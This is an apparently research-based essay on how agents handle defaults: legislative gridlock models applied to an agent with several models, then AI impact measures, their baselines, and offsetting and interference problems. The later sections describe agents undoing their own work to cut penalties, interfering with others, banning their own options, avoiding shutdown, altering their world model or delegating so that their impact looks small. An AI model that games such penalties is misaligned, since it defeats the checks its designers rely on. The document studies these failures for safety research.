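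Dziuda and Loeper prove that some fixed default gives the players at least as much in total as an inherited one, but it may have to vary with conditions, for example with a higher spending default in a recession. A single default for all conditions can do worse than an inherited one if conditions last a long time, because an inherited policy would have adapted to them. The players may disagree about which default to fix, and Dziuda and Loeper suspect that negotiations over this could suffer from the same distortion.

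### From voters to models

Dziuda and Loeper write about legislatures, and the extension to a single agent is new. Suppose that a sophisticated inertial agent is deciding whether to switch from L to R. Under each model k, it adds what it would gain now to what it would gain or lose later from having R as its default. Since R pays θ_k and L pays −θ_k, the gain now is 2θ_k. The inertia rule tells the agent to switch if and only if

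2θ_k + δ(V_k(R) − V_k(L)) > 0 for every model k.

Equivalently, θ_k must exceed c_k for every model, which is the condition for a unanimous vote. The agent's choices follow the same pattern as the committee's, although its models have no interests and cast no votes. The match is even closer in one respect, because Dziuda and Loeper have to assume that players vote as if their own vote were decisive, whereas an inertial agent's rule already compares switching with staying under each model.

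An inertial agent's models also differ from the players in the game because the models share one set of values and disagree about the odds, while the players agree about the odds and want different things. The agent therefore has to calculate V_k with model k's own probabilities. The two cases are the same if the models agree about how conditions will change and disagree only about some fixed fact that no evidence will reveal. Dziuda and Loeper come close to this case when they say that a legislator's bias on fiscal policy may depend on how optimistic the legislator is, compared with colleagues, that public policies work.

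### Refusing a temporary improvement

Suppose an agent runs a town's water supply. It draws water from a river and can switch to a well without any loss. The river is low this month, so the well is better by 2 under both of the agent's models. Next month the river will be back to normal, and the well will be better by 3 under model A but worse by 3 under model B, because the models disagree about whether the well water corrodes the pipes.

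| Value compared with staying on the river | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Well this month only, then back to the river | 2 | 2 |
| Well in both months | 5 | −1 |

The best plan on which both models agree is to use the well this month and then go back to the river. But next month the models will disagree, so the agent will keep whatever it is using. A sophisticated agent predicts that if it switches now, it will stay on the well, which is worth −1 in total under model B. So it stays on the river and passes up a gain of 2 under both models. A myopic or naive agent would switch to the well and then stay on it.

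An observer could easily mistake the refusal for a sign that, under one of the models, the well looks worse than the river this month. *How Fear of the Future Causes Political Gridlock* (Chicago Policy Review, 2017) makes a similar point about legislators, whose voting records may not reflect their beliefs.

How readily an agent refuses depends on how soon the disagreement is likely to arrive. Austen-Smith, Dziuda and colleagues (2019), in *Gridlock and inefficient policy instruments*, derive the condition for a game with two periods. Write g for the gain now, ℓ for the loss later if the players disagree, and q for the chance that they will. A player blocks a change that both players currently favour if

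g < δqℓ.

In the water example, g is 2, ℓ is 3, and δ and q are both 1, so the agent refuses. If the river had an even chance of still being low next month, the expected loss under model B would fall to 1.5 and the agent would switch.

The condition is easier to meet in a game with no last period, where the well might stay in use indefinitely. Austen-Smith and colleagues show that a player then blocks the change for good if

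(1 − δq)g < δqℓ.

With δ at 0.95 and the same gain and loss, the agent would refuse in the two-month case if the chance of a normal river were above 70%. In a task with no last month, it would refuse if that chance were above 42% each month. So an agent with a long future gives up more temporary improvements than one whose task is about to end.

Fixing the default from outside solves the problem in this example. If the agent always returns to the river when its models disagree, using the well this month is worth 2 under both models, so the agent switches under the inertia rule. A sunset clause would have the same effect if the agent could attach one to its own decision and the river became the default again when the clause expired. Austen-Smith and colleagues note that legislators often extend laws beyond their original expiry dates. An inertial agent would extend its use of the well only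 if doing so were better under both models.

A fixed default can also leave the agent worse off. In the earlier two-period example, an agent whose fixed default is X can't keep Y after the signal. Fixing the default helps the agent make temporary changes but stops it from making a good option last.

### Choosing a worse option because it is easier to leave

Austen-Smith and colleagues add a third policy to the game, one that is always worse for both players than another available policy. The players may still adopt it because they will more easily agree to repeal it. For example, economists of all political leanings tend to prefer a tax on pollution to detailed rules about how power plants must operate. Austen-Smith and colleagues suggest that some US Republicans opposed such a tax during the Obama administration because they expected rules to be easier to undo.

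An inertial agent can make the same choice. Suppose the town can also hire tanker trucks. Under both models, the trucks are better than the river by 1 this month. Next month they will be worse than the river by 1 under model A and by 5 under model B. The well is better than the trucks in both months under both models, so an agent planning for only one month would never hire them.

But if the agent hires the trucks now, both the river and the well will be better than the trucks under both models next month. The inertia rule doesn't settle which of the two the agent should then take. If it chooses the option with the better worst case, it will return to the river, since the well could be worse by 3. Hiring the trucks is therefore worth 1 in total under both models, while switching to the well is worth −1 under model B, so the agent hires the trucks.

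If the agent would choose the well next month instead, the trucks would be worth −2 under model B and the agent would stay on the river. Similarly, a player in the game is more willing to accept the worse policy if the other player is less likely to control what replaces it. When the worse policy is adopted, both players can be better off than if it had not been available. In the water example, the agent gains 1 under both models compared with staying on the river.

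### When the models agree about the default

In the water example, the models conflict over the default because model A always favours the well when they disagree. Dziuda and Loeper make a similar assumption for most of their results, that player i always likes R at least as much as player j does. In the two-period example, which model favours Y depends on the answer. The possible gains from holding Y outweigh the possible losses under every model, so the models agree that Y would be the better default even though they will disagree about Y itself.

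In both examples, the agent switches if the immediate gain plus the expected gain from the new default is positive under every model. It pays a fee to secure a default only if every model values that default at more than the fee. It refuses a temporary improvement if even one model predicts a later loss larger than the immediate gain. Refusals should therefore be more common than payments, especially for an agent with many models, though no one has measured how often either occurs.

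Agreement about the default may also break down over a longer series of decisions. Dziuda and Loeper consider players who can swap sides and who would both want L as the default if they expected sincere voting. Once player i starts voting for L more often, conflicts in which i wants R and j wants L become rarer. The remaining conflicts may be mostly ones where j wants R and i wants L, so j may start to defend R.

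### Does evidence settle the fight?

The comparison with politics is weakest where evidence can reduce the differences between the models. Legislators can know all the relevant facts and still want different things, but an inertial agent's models differ about the facts themselves, so the agent may be able to find out which is closer to the truth.

Suppose a test of the pipes has probability r of settling the corrosion question before next month's decision. If it succeeds, the agent will take the better source whatever its default is. The default matters only if the test fails, so under model B the expected loss from switching now falls from 3 to 3(1 − r). The agent switches if this loss is less than 2, which requires r to be above 1/3. If the supply has to run indefinitely, with no discounting and a fresh chance r of settling the question each month, the expected loss under model B is 3(1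 − r)/r, and the agent switches if r is above 0.6.

A chance of settling the disagreement has the same effect as impatience. If the players have a chance r of settling it before each new period, δ becomes δ(1 − r) in the committee's equation, because the default stops mattering once they agree for good. In the numerical case, an even chance of settling would lower the effective discount factor from 0.95 to 0.475. The chance of conflicting votes while the disagreement lasted would then be about 0.41 instead of 0.86, not far above the 0.34 chance that the preferences themselves conflict. Complete gridlock would also be less of a threat, because even a perfectly patient agent would expect the default to stop mattering eventually.

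An agent also has reason to expect evidence to help, because each model predicts data that, on average, fit it better than they fit its rivals. Under model B, the agent expects tests to point towards corrosion and so make a return to the river easier, while under model A it expects them to point the other way. These expectations can't both be right, but under either model the agent expects the evidence to make the default matter less.

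This helps only if the evidence narrows the disagreement. Dilation widens it, and an agent with an extreme range of models may never narrow it through ordinary observation. An agent can also get some evidence only by trying the alternative. The economist Charles Manski, in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, warns that deferring to the status quo can prevent a society from learning whether innovations work. If the only way to find out whether well water corrodes the pipes is to run it through them, an agent that keeps using river water will have the same two models the next time the river runs low.

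## Why do impact measures lead agents to undo their own work?

An impact measure penalizes an AI agent for moving the world away from some reference state. Completing a task often does this, so the agent may collect its reward and then undo its work to reduce the penalty. Researchers noticed this problem in 2018 and still disagree about how to fix it.

Impact measures penalize an agent for departing from the status quo, often for as long as the departure lasts, but the agent can still depart whenever the reward is large enough. Unlike the inertia rule, which has an agent keep its default when its models disagree, an impact measure can work with a single model.

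### Reward minus distance

Designers can't list everything an agent should leave alone. A robot that gets a reward for crossing a room gets nothing for sparing the vase in its path, so it may knock the vase over to save a few steps. An impact measure covers such omissions with a general charge for changing things. At each step t the agent receives

r_t − λ × d(s_t, b_t),

where r_t is the reward for the task, s_t is the actual state of the world, b_t is the baseline, d is the distance between them, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

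Researchers have mostly used three baselines:

- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent started.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein introduced this comparison in 2017.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had skipped only its last action.

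The starting state is the easiest to determine because the other two require the agent to predict what would have happened without its actions.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

*Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a vase on a conveyor belt that will fall off the end and break. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose λ is 1 and the distance is 1 in every step in which the vase is not where it would be in the baseline.

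In step 1, the agent takes the vase off the belt and collects 50. In the inaction baseline, the agent never acts and the vase travels on and breaks, so the saved vase differs from the baseline in all 20 steps. The agent ends up with 50 − 20 = 30.

Now suppose the agent puts the vase back on the belt in step 2. The vase travels to the end and breaks, slightly later than it would have anyway. If it is broken by step 5, as it is in the baseline, the penalty applies for only four steps and the agent ends up with 46. The agent keeps the reward for saving the vase because the task doesn't take it away when the vase breaks.

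Changing the weight λ doesn't prevent the vase from breaking. Saving the vase is worth 50 − 20λ, and saving it and then putting it back is worth 50 − 4λ, which is more for any positive λ. If λ is below 12.5, the agent saves the vase and then puts it back, and it breaks. If λ is above 12.5, both values are negative, so the agent never touches the vase and it still breaks.

With the stepwise baseline, the agent gets a penalty of 1 for taking the vase off the belt, because the vase would still be on the belt if the agent had skipped that action. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase where it is, so the agent gets no further penalty. Putting it back would add another penalty of 1.

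| Baseline | Leave the vase on the belt | Save it | Save it, then put it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | −20 | 30 | 30 |
| Inaction | 0 | 30 | 46 |
| Stepwise inaction | 0 | 49 | 48 |

With the starting-state baseline, the agent gains nothing by putting the vase back, because a broken vase is as far from its starting place as a saved one. If the distance measure counted the saved vase as closer to the start, the agent would have a reason to leave it alone.

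Offsetting means undoing the effects of one's own actions to get back to the baseline. The same incentive could appear in tasks that matter much more. If an agent found a cure for cancer, patients would live longer than in the inaction baseline, and the agent's penalty would fall if they died after all.

### The sushi on the conveyor belt

The starting-state baseline avoids offsetting in the vase example but creates another problem. Krakovna and colleagues replace the vase with a dish of sushi, which a person at the end of the belt will eat. The agent gets no reward for touching the dish.

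Suppose the person eats the sushi after step 4, and the distance is 1 in every later step if the baseline still contains the dish. The dish was there at the start, so with the starting-state baseline the agent gets a penalty of 16 for doing nothing. Pushing the dish off the belt in step 1 brings no penalty, so the agent does that and the person loses their lunch. This is interference, in which an agent keeps the world at the baseline by preventing changes it didn't cause.

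With the inaction baseline, the person also eats the sushi in the comparison world, so the agent can leave the dish alone without penalty. The stepwise baseline gives the same result, since the person would have eaten the sushi whether or not the agent skipped its last action.

### What the first experiments found

Krakovna and colleagues tested these predictions with agents that learned by trial and error in small grid worlds. Besides the vase and sushi tasks, they included one in which a box blocked the agent's way to a goal. The agent could push the box into a corner, where it would stay stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it somewhere it could still be moved.

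They also compared three ways of measuring distance. One adds up the differences in the positions of the agent and the object. Another measures how hard it would be to get back to the starting state. Their own proposal, relative reachability, measures how many possible states of the world the agent has put out of reach:

d(s_t, b_t) = Σ_s max(C(b_t, s) − C(s_t, s), 0),

where C(x, s) is a number from 0 to 1 for how easily the agent can reach state s from state x.

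Krakovna and colleagues judged the agents by a score the agents never saw. A perfect score was 43 on the box task and 50 on each belt task. An agent that jammed the box scored 35, and one that let the vase break or took the sushi scored 0. The results in the table are approximate.

| Distance measure | Baseline | Box | Vase | Sushi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Inaction | 43 | 50 | 50 |
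| Relative reachability | Starting state | 43 | 50 | 0 |
| Difference in positions | Inaction | 35 | 0 | 50 |
| Difference in positions | Starting state | 35 | 50 | 0 |
| Difficulty of returning to the start | Starting state | 35 | 50 | 0 |

On the sushi task, only the choice of baseline determined whether the agent succeeded. On the vase task, the agent with the inaction baseline and the position measure saved the vase and then put it back on the belt at low weights, and never took it off at high weights, as in the arithmetic above.

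Relative reachability passed the vase test with the inaction baseline because the agent could still break a saved vase. It had put no state out of reach, so it had no penalty to reduce. But this version counted only whether the agent could reach a state, not how long that would take. Suppose instead that C is multiplied by 0.9 for each step needed, and that breaking the saved vase takes two steps. Then C for the broken state is 0.81 instead of 1, and the agent is penalized for the 0.19 difference at every step until the vase breaks.

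Later experiments confirmed this. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of results from 2019, reports that agents offset with the inaction baseline whenever the measure took time into account, but not with the starting-state or stepwise baseline. It concludes that the baseline causes offsetting and interference, and that the distance measure can filter them out.

These tests are small, and some agents passed for the wrong reason. In a revised version of the sushi task, the agent penalized for being unable to return to the start left the sushi alone. It could not return whatever it did, so its penalty was always at the maximum and taking the sushi would not have reduced it.

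### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the stepwise baseline to stop offsetting. Their method, attainable utility preservation, measures changes in what the agent could achieve instead of changes in the world itself. The designer gives the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random. Q_i(s, a) is the most that the agent could expect to earn on goal i from now on if it took action a in state s. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

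Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|.

The agent's reward falls by λ times this sum, which Turner and colleagues divide by a scaling term so that the units of the extra goals don't matter. Breaking a vase reduces what the agent could earn on every goal that involves the vase, so the agent gets a penalty even if the designer never thought about vases. In one of the test worlds, five random goals were enough to produce careful behaviour.

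The penalty also covers gains in ability. An agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and Turner and colleagues wanted to penalize that gain.

They gave several reasons for using the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. It penalizes an agent only once for an action, while the inaction baseline does so again and again, as the vase example shows. It also never penalizes doing nothing. Finally, it accounts for how people respond to what the agent has already done, whereas the inaction baseline describes a world in which they had nothing to respond to.

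Turner and colleagues then tested versions of the method in five grid worlds, including one for offsetting and one for interference. The agent with the stepwise baseline and a model for predicting later effects passed all five. With only the baseline changed to inaction, the agent failed the offsetting test and passed the rest. With the starting-state baseline, it failed the interference test and disabled its off-switch. An ordinary agent with no impact penalty passed both the offsetting and interference tests, so the penalty created both problems in these tests. That agent broke things in other worlds, but it had no reason to put the vase back or to stop other people's activities.

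### A definition of interference

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turned the sushi example into a formal definition. The baseline policy is the rule that the agent follows by default, such as doing nothing. Set the task reward to zero, so that the agent receives only the extra reward r_aux from the impact measure. This can be negative, as a penalty is. The value of a policy π is then

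W_π = E_π[Σ_k γ^k r_aux(s_k)],

where γ is the discount factor. There is an interference incentive if some policy has a higher value than the baseline policy. In other words, an agent with no task should have no reason to do anything but follow its default.

In the sushi example with the starting-state baseline and no discounting, doing nothing is worth −16 and taking the dish is worth 0, so the agent has an interference incentive. The definition of an interference incentive doesn't cover offsetting. In the vase example with the inaction baseline, an agent with no task gets 0 for doing nothing and can't do better. It has a reason to put the vase back only after a task has given it a reason to take it off the belt.

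The paper's own impact measure rewards an agent for staying able to do tasks that it might receive later. On its own, this reward encourages interference. Suppose that the world starts in state 0, where the sushi is uneaten, and moves by default to state 1, where it is eaten, with no way back. If F(0) and F(1) are the probabilities that a later task requires each state, the agent has an interference incentive whenever

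F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1).

With γ at 0.99, this holds unless a task that needs the sushi to be eaten is at least 100 times as likely as one that needs it uneaten.

To remove the incentive to interfere, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a second agent that starts each later task from the inaction baseline. The real agent gets credit for a task only if the imaginary one can also complete it, and only once both have finished. Saving the sushi then earns nothing, because the imaginary agent finds it already eaten. They prove that this removes the incentive in worlds without chance events. In their experiments, agents took the sushi in every episode without the comparison and never with it. When a small neural network estimated the rewards, the comparison reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode.

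Chance events make the baseline harder to define. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a person will knock over a vase. The agent shouldn't stop the person in the cases where they would knock it over, and shouldn't break the vase itself in the others. It therefore has to know which case it is in, and it can't learn this from an average over both. In a simulator, designers can rerun the same random events without the agent's actions, but nobody can do this in the real world.

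### Is offsetting always bad?

The 2020 paper also reversed Krakovna's view of the stepwise baseline. In its main example, an agent opens the door of a house to go shopping, and wind will blow in and break a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. Closing the door is offsetting, because it undoes the agent's own earlier action, but anyone would want the agent to do it. The stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to close the door, because once the door is open, the broken vase is part of the default outcome. The inaction baseline does, because if the agent had never acted, the door would have stayed shut and the vase intact.

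In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna said that she had first thought the stepwise baseline was clearly better, but now preferred something closer to the inaction baseline. She blamed the vase problem on a badly designed reward. In an early version of the test, the agent kept taking the vase off the belt and putting it back to collect the reward again, so the designers changed the layout to prevent this.

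Krakovna's solution is to reward the agent for every step in which the vase is intact. Suppose the agent in the earlier example gets 2.5 per step instead of a single reward of 50. With the inaction baseline, an agent that saves the vase and leaves it alone still ends up with 30. An agent that puts the vase back earns 10 before the vase breaks, loses 4 to penalties and ends up with 6.

In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) offer a test for when offsetting is desirable. The agent should undo changes that were only a means to finishing its task, such as the open door, but not the consequences of finishing it, such as the intact vase, which are often why someone wanted the task done.

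They doubt that Krakovna's solution would work in general. A reward large enough to stop an agent from undoing its work might also be large enough to make it ignore harm that the finished work causes. Many tasks also have no clear moment of completion. Finally, an agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes has a reason to resist being switched off, because it would lose future reward, unlike an agent that has already received a single reward for the task.

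These are good objections to relying on the reward, but the stepwise baseline still fails because the agent leaves the door open. Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting is unsolved and that the field needs a new baseline. They suggest giving the agent a map of causes and effects, and letting it undo any effect except those that follow from reaching its goal. This would handle both the door and the vase, but someone would have to supply the map, and the proposal covers only tasks with a definite goal.

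On AXRP, Krakovna suggested resetting the baseline when the agent completes its task, though she called the idea a bit hacky. The shopper would close the door while the original baseline still applied, and the saved vase would then become part of the new baseline. But if an agent built a power station that began to pollute after completion, the pollution would be part of the new baseline too.

The disagreement is about which consequences people want to keep, and a baseline alone can't determine that. Krakovna said in the same interview that a useful impact measure probably can't be neutral about human values. That makes impact measures less attractive, since much of their appeal was that they might work without a full account of what people want.

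### When doing nothing is dangerous

Both inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is a reasonable standard of comparison. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent driving a car on a motorway will probably crash if it stops acting. Krakovna and colleagues had noted in 2018 that such an agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash caused by inaction would have spilled it anyway. A baseline in which the car stays safely on the road would be better, but designers would have to write a different safe policy for each task.

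The penalty can also become uninformative when every action leads to a very different future from doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues note that in a chaotic system such as the weather, even walking around changes the details of what happens later. If the distance measure includes those details, a high penalty weight stops the agent from acting at all, and a low one may let it cause serious harm. They recommend comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, rather than two exact histories.

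### Work in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has changed how the penalty measures harm and how designers set its weight more than it has changed the baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes the field's baseline as often a world where the agent takes no action. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a weighted rate of harm from the outcome, and measures harm against a reference action that the designer chooses or a baseline policy supplies. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) extends attainable utility preservation to accept scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller AI models, and adjusts the weight while the agent runs.

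Penalties can also lead an agent to do nothing useful, an old risk that has reappeared. *RLVP* (2026) reports that agents trained on a penalty alone, with no outcome reward, ended every training run with zero task success. It recommends letting the outcome reward drive the agent and using the penalty only to steer it.

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, kept the stepwise baseline for the same reasons that Turner and colleagues gave. They built grid worlds based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. In one grid world, the vat stood on the agent's shortest path to its goal. Without a side-effect penalty, the agent smashed the vat on the way and freed the trapped person in 98.7% of episodes, compared with 0.3% with the penalty.

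The agent was penalized for smashing the vat but not for leaving the person inside, because the person would also have stayed there if the agent had done nothing. Tong and colleagues had to add a separate reward for improving the person's situation, which raised the rescue rate to 99.8%.

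## Can an agent change the baseline it is measured against?

An agent can change its baseline whenever the baseline depends on what it has already done. The stepwise inaction baseline always depends on the agent's earlier actions, because it leaves out only the most recent one. Harm the agent has already set in motion can therefore become part of the baseline. Some penalties also depend on what the agent could do next, and an agent can reduce such a penalty by giving up options it never meant to use.

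### Predicting what happens if the agent stops

In its simplest form, the stepwise baseline misses harm that takes more than one step to occur. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. When the agent lets go, the vase is in the air instead of in the agent's hand, which is a small difference. By the time the vase hits the ground, skipping the latest action wouldn't save it, so the baseline also contains a broken vase and the agent gets no penalty for breaking it.

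*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) suggests accounting for delayed effects with inaction rollouts, which predict what would happen if the agent did nothing from some point on. One rollout starts just after the action, and the other starts from the world in which the agent skipped it. If the action is letting go of a vase, the vase falls and breaks in the first rollout, while the agent is still holding it in the second. The agent receives the full penalty for this difference when it lets go.

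Rollouts work well when the agent can't stop the harm once it has acted. They work badly when the agent's task requires an action that will lead to harm unless the agent then prevents it, as in the earlier example of the agent that opens the door to go shopping. The rollout ends with the wind breaking the vase, so the agent gets the penalty as soon as it opens the door, even if it is about to close the door, and it still gains nothing by doing so.

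Victoria Krakovna (posting as Vika, 2020) gives a more alarming example in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. An agent drives a car along a straight road and gets a reward for reaching the end. Once the car is moving, it keeps its speed if the agent does nothing. A pedestrian is crossing ahead at a red light. The agent should accelerate, stop at the light and then accelerate again.

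Suppose reaching the end is worth 20, and the penalty is 10 each time a comparison shows a difference in whether the pedestrian gets hurt.

| Baseline | Run the red light | Stop, then drive on |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, without rollouts | 20 | 10 |
| Stepwise, with rollouts | 10 | 0 |
| Inaction | 10 | 20 |

Under a stepwise baseline without rollouts, accelerating does no immediate harm, and by the time the car reaches the light, hitting the pedestrian is the default. Rollouts add a penalty for accelerating, but the penalty is the same whether or not the agent stops later. In both versions, braking adds a penalty of 10, because it saves someone who would have been hit if the agent had done nothing at that point. The agent has a reason to stop only under the inaction baseline, in which the car never moved.

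The extra penalty for braking would disappear if only losses counted, as in relative reachability. With rollouts, the agent would then get 10 either way, and any small disadvantage of braking, such as lost time, would lead it to run the light.

In these examples, the agent opens the door to go shopping and accelerates to reach the end of the road, not to change its baseline. The baseline changes as a result, and the agent loses its reason to clean up after itself.

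Lindner and colleagues blame part of the problem on the assumption that the agent does nothing after its current action. An agent deciding whether to jump, for example, has to judge the jump as if it couldn't prepare to land. They suggest predicting what the agent would really do next. Opening the door would then bring a penalty for the vase only if the agent was going to walk away without closing it.

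But the agent may not keep to its plan. Once the door is open, the agent still gains nothing by closing it. If it reconsiders at each step, it may therefore leave the door open, much as the naive agent in the two-period example abandoned its plan.

### Delayed effects or offsetting

The stepwise baseline treats the results of earlier actions as given, so it removes good reasons to offset along with bad ones. Krakovna describes this as a tradeoff between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding the incentive to offset. The starting-state baseline avoids the tradeoff but encourages interference.

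In the comments on the post, Stuart Armstrong objected that the agent needs to understand what its effects mean, since killing a pedestrian is terrible and making a pigeon fly off the road is fine. Krakovna replied that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo both effects, and that the distance measure should make the pedestrian count for more. But she agreed that impact measures probably can't entirely avoid relying on this kind of understanding.

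Her first fix is the one already used for the vase, an inaction baseline with a reward for every step in which the task stays done. She argues that this is less demanding for the designer than it seems, because a designer should be able to say what the task is, even though nobody can list everything an agent shouldn't do.

Her second repair is for tasks where the designer can't write such a reward. It is an early version of the reset she suggested on AXRP. The inaction baseline restarts whenever the agent receives a reward, and then describes what would have happened if the agent had stopped acting at that moment. The world can still change in this baseline. If the baseline were the state at the time of the reward, the agent would have a reason to keep everything as it was then.

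In the vase example, the agent gets 50 for taking the vase off the belt in step 1. A rollout at the restart compares the saved vase with the broken one and applies the penalty for all 20 steps at once, leaving the agent with 30. If the agent then puts the vase back, it departs from the new baseline in each of the remaining 19 steps and ends up with 11, compared with 46 under the ordinary inaction baseline.

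The rollout at the restart is essential. Suppose an agent breaks a vase in step 3 and picks up a coin for a reward in step 4. Without the rollout, the baseline includes the broken vase from step 5 onwards, and the agent gets a penalty for two steps instead of 18. It would then have a reason to hurry to the coin just to change its baseline. With the rollout, the agent gets the penalty for the later steps in advance, so hurrying doesn't reduce it.

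Krakovna also assumes that rewards are rare and that designers don't add small ones to guide the agent. If the shopper got a small reward for leaving the house, the baseline would restart with the door open. The rollout would add the penalty for the vase at that point, and closing the door afterwards wouldn't remove that penalty.

*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) considers a compromise based on time. The agent chooses a plan for a fixed period and compares it with doing nothing for the same period. When the next period begins, everything the agent has done so far becomes part of the new baseline. The shopper has a reason to close the door if the period is long enough to include the vase breaking. But the agent has no reason to undo work from long ago. Undoing it could do serious harm because people may have come to rely on it, as when a town has built houses behind a flood wall.

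This limits both problems but removes neither. The agent may still undo its task within the period, and it gets no penalty for harm that occurs afterwards. If it can influence the timing, it has a reason to delay the harm until the period ends.

Designers also have a practical reason to prefer the stepwise baseline. Standard learning methods work best when the reward depends only on the agent's latest step. The stepwise baseline depends only on the previous state, while the inaction baseline also depends on how long ago the agent started. One of Krakovna's suggestions is to pick a random number of steps, simulate both the agent and inaction for that long, and compare the results. But this requires a model of how the world responds to everything the agent might do, whereas inaction rollouts need only a model of what happens when it does nothing.

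Alexander Turner suggested in the same discussion that designers could train a simple default policy and use it as the baseline instead of doing nothing. If the default driver stopped at red lights, the agent could brake without a penalty. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* mentions a related idea from Kosoy (2021), in which the baseline is an agent that always leaves the decision to a human. Turner also liked the idea of comparing each possible future with the world as it is now. However, an agent that is running now and could keep running would treat its own shutdown as a large change, giving it a strong reason to avoid being switched off.

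### Giving up an option the agent would never use

Armstrong also argued that the stepwise penalty makes an agent inconsistent over time. His example uses attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an agent for changes in how well it could pursue a set of extra goals. The example shows that an agent may restrict its own future actions just to reduce its penalty.

A robot on a grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. It gets a reward of r the first time it stands on a blue button, which is eight steps away along a corridor. The only extra goal is a red button worth p, in a side passage to the south. The robot never collects p, but the penalty depends on how soon it could. With a discount factor of γ per step, the red button is worth pγⁿ to a robot n steps away from it. Moving from n steps away to m steps away therefore brings a penalty of

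p|γⁿ − γᵐ|.

The robot starts seven steps from the red button. The direct route to the blue button passes within three steps of the red one before taking the robot back to seven. A detour of 46 steps avoids the red button and takes the robot as far as 30 steps away from it. Armstrong adds up the penalties without discounting the later ones, which gives these totals:

Direct route: rγ⁸ − 2p(γ³ − γ⁷)

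Detour: rγ⁴⁶ − 2p(γ⁷ − γ³⁰)

Now suppose that the robot can ban itself from moving south for the next n turns, without using up a turn. The fastest way to the red button would then be to walk to the square above the passage, wait for the ban to end and take three steps south. The ban brings a single penalty for this delay. If it lasts long enough, the robot can then walk to the blue button with no further penalty, because walking no longer affects how soon it could reach the red one. Its total is

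rγ⁸ − p(γ⁷ − γⁿ⁺³).

The table shows the results when γ is 0.9, r is 2, p is 1 and the ban lasts 12 turns.

| Plan | Penalty | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 |
| Direct route | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Detour | 0.87 | −0.86 |
| Ban, then direct route | 0.27 | 0.59 |

The robot would give up almost 0.23 to be able to ban itself from moving south, although it was never going to do so. The ban only changes what the robot could have done, which is what the penalty depends on, whereas Odysseus's ropes stopped him from doing something he would otherwise have done. The robot has no other reason to ban itself, so this is default-shaping in the full sense, unlike opening the door.

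The length of the ban matters. Twelve turns is just enough to cover the walk, since the robot needs eight to reach the blue button and would need four more to get back to the square above the passage. Compared with the direct route, this ban reduces the penalty by

pγ³(1 − γ⁴)²(2 + γ⁴),

which is positive for every γ between 0 and 1. Armstrong's own ban lasts more than 30 turns. A ban that long reduces the robot's abilities so much that it beats the direct route only if γ is below about 0.91. So the incentive is real, but it favours restrictions that fit the task closely.

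The other baselines have the same weakness. With the starting-state or inaction baseline, the robot in the comparison stays seven steps from the red button. The real robot gets a penalty whenever it could reach the button in fewer steps, so it would gain by making sure it never could.

### Is self-restriction a problem?

Rohin Shah replied that the inconsistency depends on how designers model the ban. An agent that maximizes a fixed reward normally has no reason to limit its own choices. The agent in Armstrong's example does have a reason, because the ban affects the penalty but isn't part of the modelled environment. If each state in the model recorded whether the ban was in force, the agent would be consistent in the technical sense.

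The agent would still choose the ban. Shah acknowledged this and restated the problem as a penalty that depends on whether the agent has restricted itself, which is not what designers want. Armstrong reached a similar conclusion in a follow-up. Instead of removing "go south" from its list of actions, the robot could put itself in a state where going south does nothing, for example by jamming a wheel. Mathematically, this would be an ordinary move from one state to another, but the robot would behave as if it had removed the action.

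The incentive arises because the penalty depends on the best the agent could do from each state. A penalty that only counted broken vases wouldn't give the robot a reason to ban itself, because the ban doesn't affect any vases. Penalizing only losses of ability can also help. With the numbers in the table, the direct route would then have a penalty of 0.25, less than the 0.27 for the ban, so the robot would walk. But with γ below about 0.89, the robot would choose the ban again. Penalizing only losses would also remove the penalty for gaining power, a penalty that Turner and colleagues wanted.

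Turner accepted that Armstrong had found a key problem, but noted that other baselines share it and that some self-restriction is welcome. If an agent needs more power to do its task, it might gain that power in a narrow form that is useless for anything else. Most people would prefer this to an agent that becomes more capable in general. The robot's ban is likewise harmless because the robot really does lose the ability to go south for a while.

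A restriction that the agent only promises to follow would be more worrying. If the program calculating the penalty rules out whatever the agent promises not to do, the agent could promise never to do anything that would bring more than the smallest possible penalty. The program would then leave all the agent's other options out of the calculation. A separate program could instead calculate the penalty as if the agent had never restricted itself, but it would have to distinguish limits the agent chose from those it couldn't help, such as a wheel that broke by accident.

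The agent may also be able to change the predictions behind the baseline. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent that uses its own model of the world to estimate its impact has a reason to alter that model so that its actions appear to change little. They found hardly any research on this. They also note that an agent can weaken a penalty on its own abilities by delegating work to another agent.

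### Fixing the default in advance

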